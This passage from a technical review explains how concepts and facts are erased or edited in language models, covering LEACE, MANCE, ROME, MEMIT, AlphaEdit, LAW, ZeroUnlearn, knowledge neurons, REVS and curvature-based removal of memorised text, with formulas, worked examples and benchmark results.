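| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
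| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had little effect, so the damage comes from what the removed directions contain. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. But SAL and LEACE remove the same linear information and do different amounts of damage, so some of the damage depends on how the edit is done. LEACE may also have side effects. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone, so the experiment doesn't produce usable models.

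They also edited one layer of BERT at a time. To erase part of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left it partly predictable. Erasure with LEACE did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, although linear probes predicted part of speech best from earlier layers. So the model may not depend on a concept most at the layer where a probe detects it best.

LEACE can also make hidden states longer. In the worked example, it changes (0, 2) into (1, 2). At some layers of some models, the states grew so much that the outputs became invalid, so Belrose and colleagues blended LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE increased the total variance. The blend keeps the guarantee because both matrices reduce the covariance with the label to zero.

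*Hidden not Deleted* gives a lower limit on this kind of stretching when an edit deletes one direction and keeps another exactly. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is ρ, the edit must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). Removing one concept without disturbing the other therefore gets harder as they overlap more, with the minimum factor rising from about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 to about 7 at ρ = 0.99.

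### What non-linear classifiers can recover

Two classes can have the same average hidden state and still differ greatly. Suppose that after an edit, every hidden state in class A is 0, while in class B three quarters are 1 and one quarter are −3. Both averages are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, but the rule "answer A if the value is 0, and B otherwise" is always right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can be informative by some measures. In this example, a random member of B has a higher value than a member of A 75% of the time. The guarantee covers average convex loss, but not every way of using a linear score.

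Real hidden states show the same problem. Before INLP existed, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word vectors from which an earlier method had removed a gender direction in *Lipstick on a Pig*. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words such as "she" than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". When they sorted the 1,000 most strongly gendered words into two clusters by similarity, the clusters matched the original male and female associations for 92.5% of the words. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the edit.

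INLP removed those clusters almost completely, but a small neural network still recovered gender from the GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy. A non-linear classifier of the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so information may remain even when one classifier fails to find it. Words also kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original gender association and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

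More recent language models give similar results. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested 13 of them, with up to 27 billion parameters, on three concepts: gender, sycophancy and response safety. After LEACE, a newly trained non-linear probe was still 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common label. The probe's accuracy fell to chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. LEACE equalises the classes' averages but not their spread, and a non-linear probe can use the difference in spread. When Avitan and colleagues also removed the two directions in which the spread differed most, the probe's advantage fell to about 9 points.

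Non-linear erasure can remove more of a concept, but it can also reduce accuracy on other properties. The full version of MANCE repeatedly trains a non-linear probe and moves each hidden state to reduce the probe's success, while keeping it close to hidden states that real text produces. When the researchers allowed accuracy on a related property to fall by up to three points, the probe's average advantage fell to zero in the 37 combinations that stayed within that limit. Obliviator, a competing method, left an advantage of 4 points. In its developers' own tests, reported in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), Obliviator did reach chance, while the best earlier methods stayed 8 to 14 points above it. The developers also found that complete erasure reduced accuracy on the main task more when the training sample was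 skewed. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input, so it doesn't always fit back into the language model.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) offer a guarantee against non-linear classifiers, but they assume that the concept is statistically independent of everything else worth keeping, and gender and profession are not independent in the biographies. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can protect against every non-linear classifier while leaving the rest of the hidden state intact, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated.

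This matters more for a language model than for a linear classifier, because the MLP layers after the edit are non-linear and may be able to use information that no linear probe detects.

### In the weights or at run time

An editor can merge a projection into the weights of a linear layer directly before or after it. If P is the projection and the next layer multiplies the hidden state x by a matrix M, then M(Px) = (MP)x, so the editor can replace M with MP and discard P. Ravfogel and colleagues use this identity for the last layer of a classifier. If the projection instead follows a layer with matrix N, the editor can replace N with PN. *MidSteer* (2026) does this for LEACE with the output matrix of an attention block, and the edited model runs as fast as the original. LEACE's constant term goes into the layer's bias.

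Each hidden state in a transformer is a running sum to which every layer adds. Editing one matrix stops that matrix from adding anything along the chosen direction, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the edit does not affect other routes into the sum. The token embeddings or another layer can still add the same component. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) describes a permanent edit of this kind, which projects directions associated with toxic text out of MLP weights. Choosing the directions poorly can badly damage the model's other abilities.

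Other edits have to act at run time. MANCE looks up the nearest stored hidden states for each new input, which no fixed matrix can do. One version of LEACE makes an even smaller change but needs the true label of every input. Run-time edits count as suppression under the definitions used here, because they leave the weights unchanged and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. Folding the projection into the weights makes it harder to undo, but the concept may still be recoverable from the unedited weights.

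An edit that only shrinks a direction is even weaker. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that a new linear classifier can compensate exactly with larger weights.

### From a property to a body of knowledge

All these methods need labelled examples, and LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* fitted LEACE on just 120 examples and tested new linear probes on other examples. The probes still reached 66% and 73% accuracy in two comparisons, where chance was 50%. When a random direction was removed instead, they reached 89% and 93%.

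Part of speech is an unusually convenient concept to remove. It has 18 categories in the BERT experiment, every token belongs to one of them, and software can label millions of tokens automatically. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, with measurements of how the model behaves.

A body of knowledge such as Harry Potter has no comparable label. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) defines successful removal of such knowledge as a lasting change to the weights, after which the model no longer reliably produces knowledge about the subject, even under attack. An editor could label passages as being about Harry Potter or not, and keep linear classifiers from detecting the difference. But this would remove a signal about the topic of the text, and the model could still associate characters, places and events with one another. Changing one of those associations means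 changing what the model retrieves for a particular subject.

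## How does an editor locate and overwrite a single fact?

The language model GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To make it answer "Paris", an editor has to find the weights that supply "Seattle" and change them without disturbing the many other facts that depend on the same weights. Researchers call this locate-then-edit. ROME edits one matrix in one MLP layer, and most later editors build on its formula.

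### The MLP layer as a memory

Leaving out constant terms, the calculation in an MLP layer can be written as a sum, where x is the token's hidden state and f is the nonlinear function between the layer's two matrices:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The vectors kᵢ, called keys, come from the first matrix, and the vectors vᵢ, called values, come from the second. The number mᵢ measures how well the input matches key i, and the layer adds up the values, each weighted by its mᵢ. A layer typically has four times as many keys as its hidden state has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

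Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, checked whether keys and values in a trained model have recognisable content. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 keys each. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

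To interpret a value, they multiplied it by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. In the upper layers, the value's highest-scoring word matched the word that followed its key's strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. In the lower ten layers, the two words almost never matched.

A single key and its value rarely determine a layer's output, so deleting one value would seldom delete a fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value.

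ROME uses a coarser version of the same idea. It treats the whole list of numbers (m₁, m₂, m₃, …) as one key, k, and the layer's whole output as one value. The second matrix, W, turns keys into values by the rule value = Wk. The rest of this section uses "key" and "value" in this sense.

### Finding the layer

Meng and colleagues choose the layer with a procedure called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt:

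1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and they record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model no longer has a clear subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carries information the model needs for the answer.

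The measure of a state's importance is

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss. This effect in the middle of the network was the new finding. States just before the output also had a large effect, as expected.

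A hidden state contains contributions from both attention and MLP layers, so the researchers also restored these separately. Restoring the MLP output of one layer had almost no effect. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring layers recovered 6.6 points at the subject's last token, compared with 1.6 points for attention. In another test, they restored a hidden state but held the later MLP outputs at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they matter because later MLP layers process them.

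The last token of the subject isn't always the decisive one. For "Windows Media Player", the model seems to retrieve the manufacturer when it processes "Windows".

ROME edits one preset layer per model, chosen from averaged results, instead of tracing each fact first. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J. To check the choice of location, Meng and colleagues tried edits at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits at the subject's last token worked best, and those around layer 18 generalized best to paraphrases. This agrees with the tracing results on average, though later researchers dispute whether tracing identifies the best layer for a given fact.

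### Writing the new fact

Once the layer is fixed, ROME needs a key that stands for the subject and a value that leads to the new answer.

To compute the key k\*, the editor runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "The Space Needle", records the input to W at the subject's last token in each, and averages these inputs. Averaging makes the key depend less on what comes before the name.

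The value, v\*, comes from ROME's gradient-descent search. With v\* in place of the layer's output at the subject's last token, the search makes the following sum as small as possible:

−log P("Paris" | prompt) + change in predictions after "The Space Needle is a"

The first term makes "Paris" likely. The second penalises changes in how the model classifies the subject, so that it still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

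The editor then changes W so that it maps k\* to v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the original matrix, and Ŵ is the edited one.
- v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer now gives.
- C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. It records which directions keys commonly take. The original training keys are unavailable, so the editor estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia.
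- Λ is the gap, divided by a number that makes the edit exactly the right size.

The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. Let V be the values that belong with the keys K. The editor wants ŴK to stay as close to V as possible, on condition that Ŵk\* = v\*. The standard method for such problems, with Λ as the multiplier for the condition, gives

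ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

The derivation assumes that training had found the best W for the old pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting this from the equation for Ŵ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ.

### Why an edit leaks to similar subjects

A small example shows how the formula affects other facts. Each key and value has two numbers, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so every key is its own value. The subject's key is k\* = (1, 0), and the new value is v\* = (0, 1).

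The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the divisor is 1. The update is therefore the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), or [[−1, 0], [1, 0]], and the edited matrix is

Ŵ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The edited matrix maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and leaves the value for the key (0, 1) unchanged. But if another subject has the key (0.8, 0.6), the edit unintentionally changes its value from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4).

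For any key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × s, where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The number s is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with k\*. For the key (0.8, 0.6), s is 0.8, so the subject with that key receives 80% of an edit meant for another subject. If the keys of the Space Needle and another Seattle landmark overlap this much, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris will probably affect answers about the other landmark.

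The matrix C is meant to reduce such damage. Suppose that keys in ordinary text vary most along the diagonal, with C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The nearby key (0.8, 0.6) lies close to the diagonal, and its s falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Its new value is (0.3, 1.1), which is closer to the original. Because the edit still maps (1, 0) exactly to (0, 1), ROME reduces the change to common keys by increasing the change to rare ones. For example, the key (0, 1), which the first edit didn't affect, now gives (0.5, 0.5).

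### Many facts at once

ROME's exact condition covers only one fact. To edit thousands together, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT drops the exact condition and finds the best compromise between old and new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this change as relaxing ROME's equality constraint to a least-squares term.

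Let K₀ and M₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and M₁ the new ones. The original weights W₀ satisfy W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ, as before. Weights that fit both sets as well as possible satisfy

(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W₀ removes the unknown old values:

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (M₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ

Writing R for the gaps M₁ − W₀K₁ and C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ gives the update

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

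The editor estimates C₀ from sample text and multiplies it by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect old facts. In the two-number example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT moves the value of (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). The nearby key (0.8, 0.6) now gives (0.4, 1.0), so its output also moves half as far as it did under ROME.

MEMIT makes up for its weaker edits by using several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first searches for the hidden state that layer 8 should produce at the subject's last token. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the change needed to reach that state. This edit alters the inputs of every later layer, so MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing. It continues this way up to layer 8, which supplies all that remains.

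### Leaving chosen keys untouched

MEMIT trades off preserving old facts against storing new ones. AlphaEdit, published in 2024, instead constrains the update to protect the old facts. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, describe the method as restricting the update to directions that the preserved knowledge doesn't use, and they build a similar projection for one of their own methods.

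The requirement is that ΔK₀ = 0, so that every protected key keeps its value. To meet it, the editor decomposes K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions and collects those along which the protected keys have no component. These directions form the null space. If the columns of U are the null-space directions, then P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto them, and PK₀ = 0. Any update of the form Δ = DP therefore gives ΔK₀ = DPK₀ = 0, whatever D is. The editor is free to choose D to fit the new facts. Minimising the remaining error plus the size of the update gives

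Δ = RK̃ᵀ(K̃K̃ᵀ + I)⁻¹, where K̃ = PK₁

This is MEMIT's formula with projected keys, and with the identity matrix in place of C₀.

Suppose the editor in the example protects (0.8, 0.6) and still maps (1, 0) exactly to (0, 1). The edited matrix is then approximately [[0, 1.33], [1, −0.33]]. The protected key keeps its value of (0.8, 0.6), but the unprotected key (0, 1) now gives (1.33, −0.33), a larger error than either version of ROME caused for that key.

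Keys in a real layer have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to avoid collisions. But the guarantee covers only the sampled keys and their combinations. If the sampled keys spanned every direction, there would be no null space, and no edit would be possible. In practice, an editor has to treat directions the sample barely uses as if they were unused, so the protection is approximate.

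### What the benchmarks count

Most tests of these methods use CounterFact or zsRE. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from 21,919 facts, each paired with a false alternative to which the model initially assigns a low probability. Every record has two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is correct.

The efficacy score only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers. An edited model that gives the new answer, "Paris", 2% and the old answer, "Seattle", 1% passes, even if it would write something else. ROME's edits were much stronger than the test requires. In GPT-2 XL, they made the new answer 98 percentage points more probable than the old one on average.

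zsRE consists of questions with real answers, and so tests whether an editor can add correct information. It is stricter about the edited fact, because the new answer must be the model's top prediction. It is weaker on specificity, because it checks only an unrelated fact.

The table shows results for GPT-J on CounterFact, in per cent. The single-edit results come from the ROME paper, which tested each edit separately on 2,000 records. The other rows come from Meng and colleagues' tests of MEMIT.

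| Edit | New answer preferred, edited prompt | New answer preferred, paraphrases | Correct answer preferred, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, one fact | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME, 10,000 facts in succession | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 facts | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

A single ROME edit works very well, but performance is already declining by 32 successive edits, and after 10,000 the model chooses between the original and new answers about as accurately as chance. MEMIT keeps most of its success at 10,000 edits, though the model's preferred answer also changes for about one neighbouring fact in ten. On zsRE, a model with 10,000 MEMIT edits answered 96.7% of questions and 89.7% of paraphrases correctly. Fine-tuning scores well on the edited prompts, but it made the model's free text so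 repetitive that Meng and colleagues call it a complete failure.

MEMIT has less of an advantage when it makes edits one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J, using 2,000 facts from CounterFact. Scores on neighbouring facts fell continuously, as they did with ROME, but MEMIT lost just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

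Efficacy has remained high in newer experiments. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three other weight-editing methods (RECT, PRUNE and CoME) on CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Across all 15 combinations of method and model, efficacy ranged from 85% for RECT on Llama 3 to 97% for both AlphaEdit and MEMIT on GPT-J. Efficacy measures whether the edits changed the answers to the tested prompts, not whether the old answers were gone, and Baser and colleagues went on to recover most of them.

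### From overwriting to deletion

Someone who wants a phone number removed doesn't want the model to give out a different one. An editor can use the same formulas to delete a fact by choosing another target when searching for the new value.

A simple target is the end-of-text marker. After the edit, the model produces nothing after "The mother tongue of David is". The target can also be a refusal such as "I don't know", or an irrelevant word. Alternatively, an editor can search for a value that makes the old answer as improbable as possible, without specifying a replacement. The model will then usually produce the next most probable answer. An editor can also aim for a neutral vector instead of a word.

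Lin and colleagues compared three targets when deleting 50 facts from Llama 3.2 3B. On CounterFact, the old answer scored 0.4% with the end marker as the target, 1.0% with "I don't know." and 0.2% with "Hello.". On zsRE, it scored between 27% and 28% with all three. The choice of target made little difference to how well the deletion removed the old answer, though users would notice the different replies.

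### Deletion without a replacement

Writing an end marker for every unwanted fact still adds new associations to a layer with limited capacity. In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (2025, first released in 2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues present LAW, a method that tries to delete facts without writing anything in their place.

Ideally, they would refit the layer to all its old pairs except the unwanted ones. Least squares gives a formula for this, but it needs the values that the layer learned in training, and nobody has a list of them. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a change Δ that disturbs the unwanted keys K_w as much as possible and other keys K only a little:

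maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

β limits how much the edit may disturb the other keys. An optimiser has to search for Δ itself, so LAW is a borderline case between editing and training.

The search depends heavily on where it starts. With GPT-2 XL on zsRE and β = 0.2, a random start left 88% of the facts in place, while starting from MEMIT's end-marker edits left 0.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that random starts lead to poor local solutions. The objective may also contribute, because it gives Δ and −Δ the same score, even if one pushes the output away from the old answer and the other pushes it further towards that answer. Starting from MEMIT's edits gives the search a direction that the objective doesn't provide.

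For the largest test, the researchers collected 332,036 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-2 XL could answer 26,896 of them and GPT-J 40,182, and the researchers tried to remove only the facts each model could answer. A fact counted as remaining if the correct answer appeared within ten generated tokens. The reasoning column shows average accuracy on three standard tests of language understanding and science questions.

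| Method | GPT-2 XL, facts remaining (%) | GPT-2 XL, reasoning (%) | GPT-J, facts remaining (%) | GPT-J, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 65.6 |
| MEMIT with end marker | 29.7 | 50.3 | 25.4 | 64.4 |
| LAW | 19.3 | 48.3 | 13.9 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuning on end marker | 4.5 | 33.1 | 1.6 | 48.7 |

LAW removes more facts than MEMIT and weakens reasoning slightly more, but thousands of facts remain in each model. It did better on smaller sets of facts. On CounterFact, GPT-J could recall 5,702 facts before editing. It could still recall 3% of them after LAW, compared with 21% after MEMIT.

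### Removing the old output direction

LAW never says where the output should go. ZeroUnlearn, the method of Lin and colleagues, specifies both a neutral destination and a direction to avoid. Let K_f be the keys of the facts to forget, M_f the values the layer now gives for them, and M_n the neutral values, such as those that lead to the end marker. The edited matrix W̃ should make three things small:

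‖M_fᵀW̃K_f‖² + ‖W̃K_f − M_n‖² + ‖W̃K₀ − M₀‖²

The first term is zero when the new outputs are perpendicular to the old ones. The second moves the new outputs to the neutral values, and the third uses 100,000 samples of general text to keep other facts unchanged.

Instead of adding a matrix to W, ZeroUnlearn multiplies W by one, so that W̃ = DW. Singular value decomposition finds the directions V that the old values occupy, and P = I − VVᵀ removes them. If D begins with P, the first term is exactly zero. After adding a penalty on the size of the change, Lin and colleagues obtain

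D = P(A + W)Wᵀ(W(B + I)Wᵀ)⁻¹

Here A = M_nK_fᵀ + M₀K₀ᵀ combines the target values with their keys, and B = K_fK_fᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ depends only on the keys.

In the two-number example, with K₀K₀ᵀ equal to the identity, the old value is (1, 0) and P sets the first number of every output to zero. The formula gives W̃ = [[0, 0], [0.33, 1]]. The edited key (1, 0) now produces (0, 0.33), which contains nothing of the old value. The nearby key (0.8, 0.6) produces (0, 0.87), so the edit has zeroed the first number of its output too.

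This side effect follows from the design. AlphaEdit's projection acts on a layer's inputs and protects chosen keys, but ZeroUnlearn's acts on the outputs, so the layer can no longer produce output along the removed directions for any subject. Removing fifty facts removes at most 50 directions out of thousands, but related facts may well depend on the same directions. On Llama 3.2, accuracy on neighbouring CounterFact prompts was 20.6% after 10 facts were removed, 14.9% after 50 and 12.2% after 1,000.

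With 50 facts from CounterFact, ZeroUnlearn reduced the score for the old answer to 0% in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. For larger sets, Lin and colleagues use a variant, ZeroUnlearn-GD, which adds a matrix to W and protects other keys as AlphaEdit does. This variant also has an exact formula, but it requires inverting a matrix with d² rows, where d is the number of values in the hidden state, so they use gradient descent.

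The table gives their results, in per cent, for removing 1,000 facts from Llama 3.2 3B. Lower scores are better for old answers, and higher scores are better for neighbours.

| Method | CounterFact, old answer | CounterFact, old answer to paraphrases | CounterFact, neighbours | zsRE, old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 33.8 |
| ROME | 21.9 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 33.7 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 29.8 |
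| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 25.3 |

ROME's figures are almost identical to the unedited model's, and they were just as close in the tests with 50 facts, even though ROME almost always succeeds when it is used to write a new answer. The comparison's setup may explain this.

The other three methods rank in the same order in every column, and those that remove more of the old answers do more harm to neighbouring facts. ZeroUnlearn-GD removes every old answer on the original CounterFact prompts, but about a quarter of the old score remains on paraphrases, and accuracy on neighbours falls by two fifths. On zsRE, three quarters of the old score remains. Lin and colleagues also tested the original ZeroUnlearn on RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge. At its first difficulty level, the score for the old answers fell only from 39.7%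 to 35.7%.

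## Can neurons or features be removed instead of single facts?

Editing a model fact by fact requires a list of the facts. For a concept such as uranium, the list would have to cover every relation the model has learned, and nobody can be sure that it is complete. The alternative is to find and remove the units inside the network that produce the unwanted content. The simplest unit is the neuron. Each neuron adds its activation mᵢ times its value vector vᵢ to the output of its MLP layer, so replacing vᵢ with zeros removes that contribution for every input.

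### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT. Their prompts leave a blank for the model to fill, as in "The capital of Ireland is __". If a neuron's activation on that prompt is w, its attribution score is

score = w × ∫₀¹ (slope of P("Dublin") at activation αw) dα

The integral adds up the changes in the probability of "Dublin" as the activation rises from zero to w. Because the formula varies only that neuron, the score equals the drop in probability when the neuron is turned off. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 60% with the neuron on and 45% with it off, the score is 0.15.

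A neuron can also score highly because it supports the grammar of the sentence. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative, since two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average when they were about the same relation and 0.09 when they were about different relations.

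Switching off the neurons that the attribution score identified for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Switching off the most active neurons instead lowered it by only 1.5%. The attribution score therefore finds neurons that matter, but about 70% of the probability remains without them.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase four whole relations that often contain personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero. The table shows the effect on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

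| Erased relation | This relation, before | This relation, after | Other relations, before | Other relations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 120.3 | 121.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 143.6 | 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 120.1 | 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | 138.0 | 151.9 |

BERT has 36,864 such neurons, so deleting 20 is a very small edit, and it affected the chosen relation much more than the others. But BERT was already bad at predicting two of these relations. Its perplexity for places of birth was 1,450 before the edit, so there was little knowledge to remove. For citizenship, the relation it predicted best, perplexity rose only from 28 to 38.

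### Pruning neurons by comparing two datasets

Attribution scores need a prompt with a known answer. To remove a broader ability, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, measure how important each neuron is on two datasets, one that requires the ability and one that represents everything else. They then delete the neurons that matter much more for the first. Selective Synaptic Dampening makes a similar comparison in image classifiers but shrinks individual weights instead of deleting neurons. Another pruning method, DEPN, ranks neurons by a gradient-based measure of how much they contribute to leaks of private data, according to *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025).

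Pochinkov and Schoots found that pruning MLP neurons did less collateral damage than pruning attention neurons. They suggest this may have happened because the models they used, OPT and Galactica, were trained with dropout, which randomly switched off MLP neurons and may have encouraged them to specialise. If so, the finding may not carry over to models trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots also hypothesise that pruning will eradicate a behaviour more often than other methods do.

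### Memorised personal data

Some private information is a fixed string, such as an email address that a model can reproduce from its training text. To suppress such a string, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, keep the neurons but rewrite their value vectors:

1. Choose the two rarest tokens in the string. An attacker needs every token, so hiding these can be enough.
2. Multiply the hidden state at each layer by the model's output matrix, and find the layers where a chosen token already ranks near the top of the vocabulary.
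3. In each of these layers, take the neurons that the prompt activates most strongly. Among them, pick the one whose value vector most favours the token.
4. Convert that value vector into vocabulary scores, lower the token's score, and convert the result back with the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix.
5. Continue with further neurons until the token has fallen far enough in the ranking or the edit reaches a preset number of neurons.

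The researchers found 288 sentences in GPT-J's training data that led the model to reproduce an email address exactly. They removed half of the addresses and used the other half to measure specificity. Their efficacy score is 100% if at least one of the two chosen tokens always falls outside the model's top 99 predictions. REVS scored 97.2%, compared with 88.2% for a version of MEMIT adapted to lower the probability of the same tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed. But the model could reproduce only 69% of the addresses it was supposed to keep after REVS, and 58% after MEMIT.

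In a second test, Ashuach and colleagues trained GPT-J to memorise invented social security numbers, each of which followed five different prompts. They edited the model using one prompt and tested it on the other four, where REVS scored 80.2% and MEMIT 61.2%. MEMIT was better at preserving the other numbers, scoring 84.2% against 70.3% for REVS.

An email address that no longer appears in the output may still be visible in earlier layers. The researchers simulated an attacker who converts the hidden state at every layer into vocabulary scores and collects the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, because an extremely low score is as suspicious as an extremely high one. After REVS, the average score for email addresses was 81.1% at the weakest layer. Some addresses were therefore easier to extract from inside the network than from its output.

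### Verbatim passages

REVS requires a list of the strings to remove. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to stop a model from reciting its training text in general, without such a list. It uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight changes. The loss on a single memorised passage is very sensitive to weight changes in certain directions. These directions differ between passages, so the sensitivity mostly averages out over a lot of text. Directions that many inputs use still have high curvature on average, so the method keeps those directions and deletes the rest.

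For a weight matrix W, they record the inputs a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, using about 20 million tokens. They then compute

A = average of aaᵀ, and G = average of ggᵀ

The eigenvectors of A and G divide W into components. Component (i, j) connects the j-th input direction to the i-th output direction, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ are the eigenvalues of G and A. The editor keeps the components with the highest estimated curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the others to zero. Suppose G has eigenvalues 5 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The four products are 20, 5, 4 and 1, which sum to 30. If the chosen share is 60%, the first component is enough and the edit deletes the other three.

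Merullo and colleagues applied the curvature edit to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training data are public. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and to 16.1% on a separate set of historical quotations. BalancedSubnet, a trained mask over individual weights, did about as well on passages like those in its forget set (6.0%), but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8 with the curvature edit and to 23.6 with the mask. The curvature edit still relied on some labelled examples, because the researchers used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

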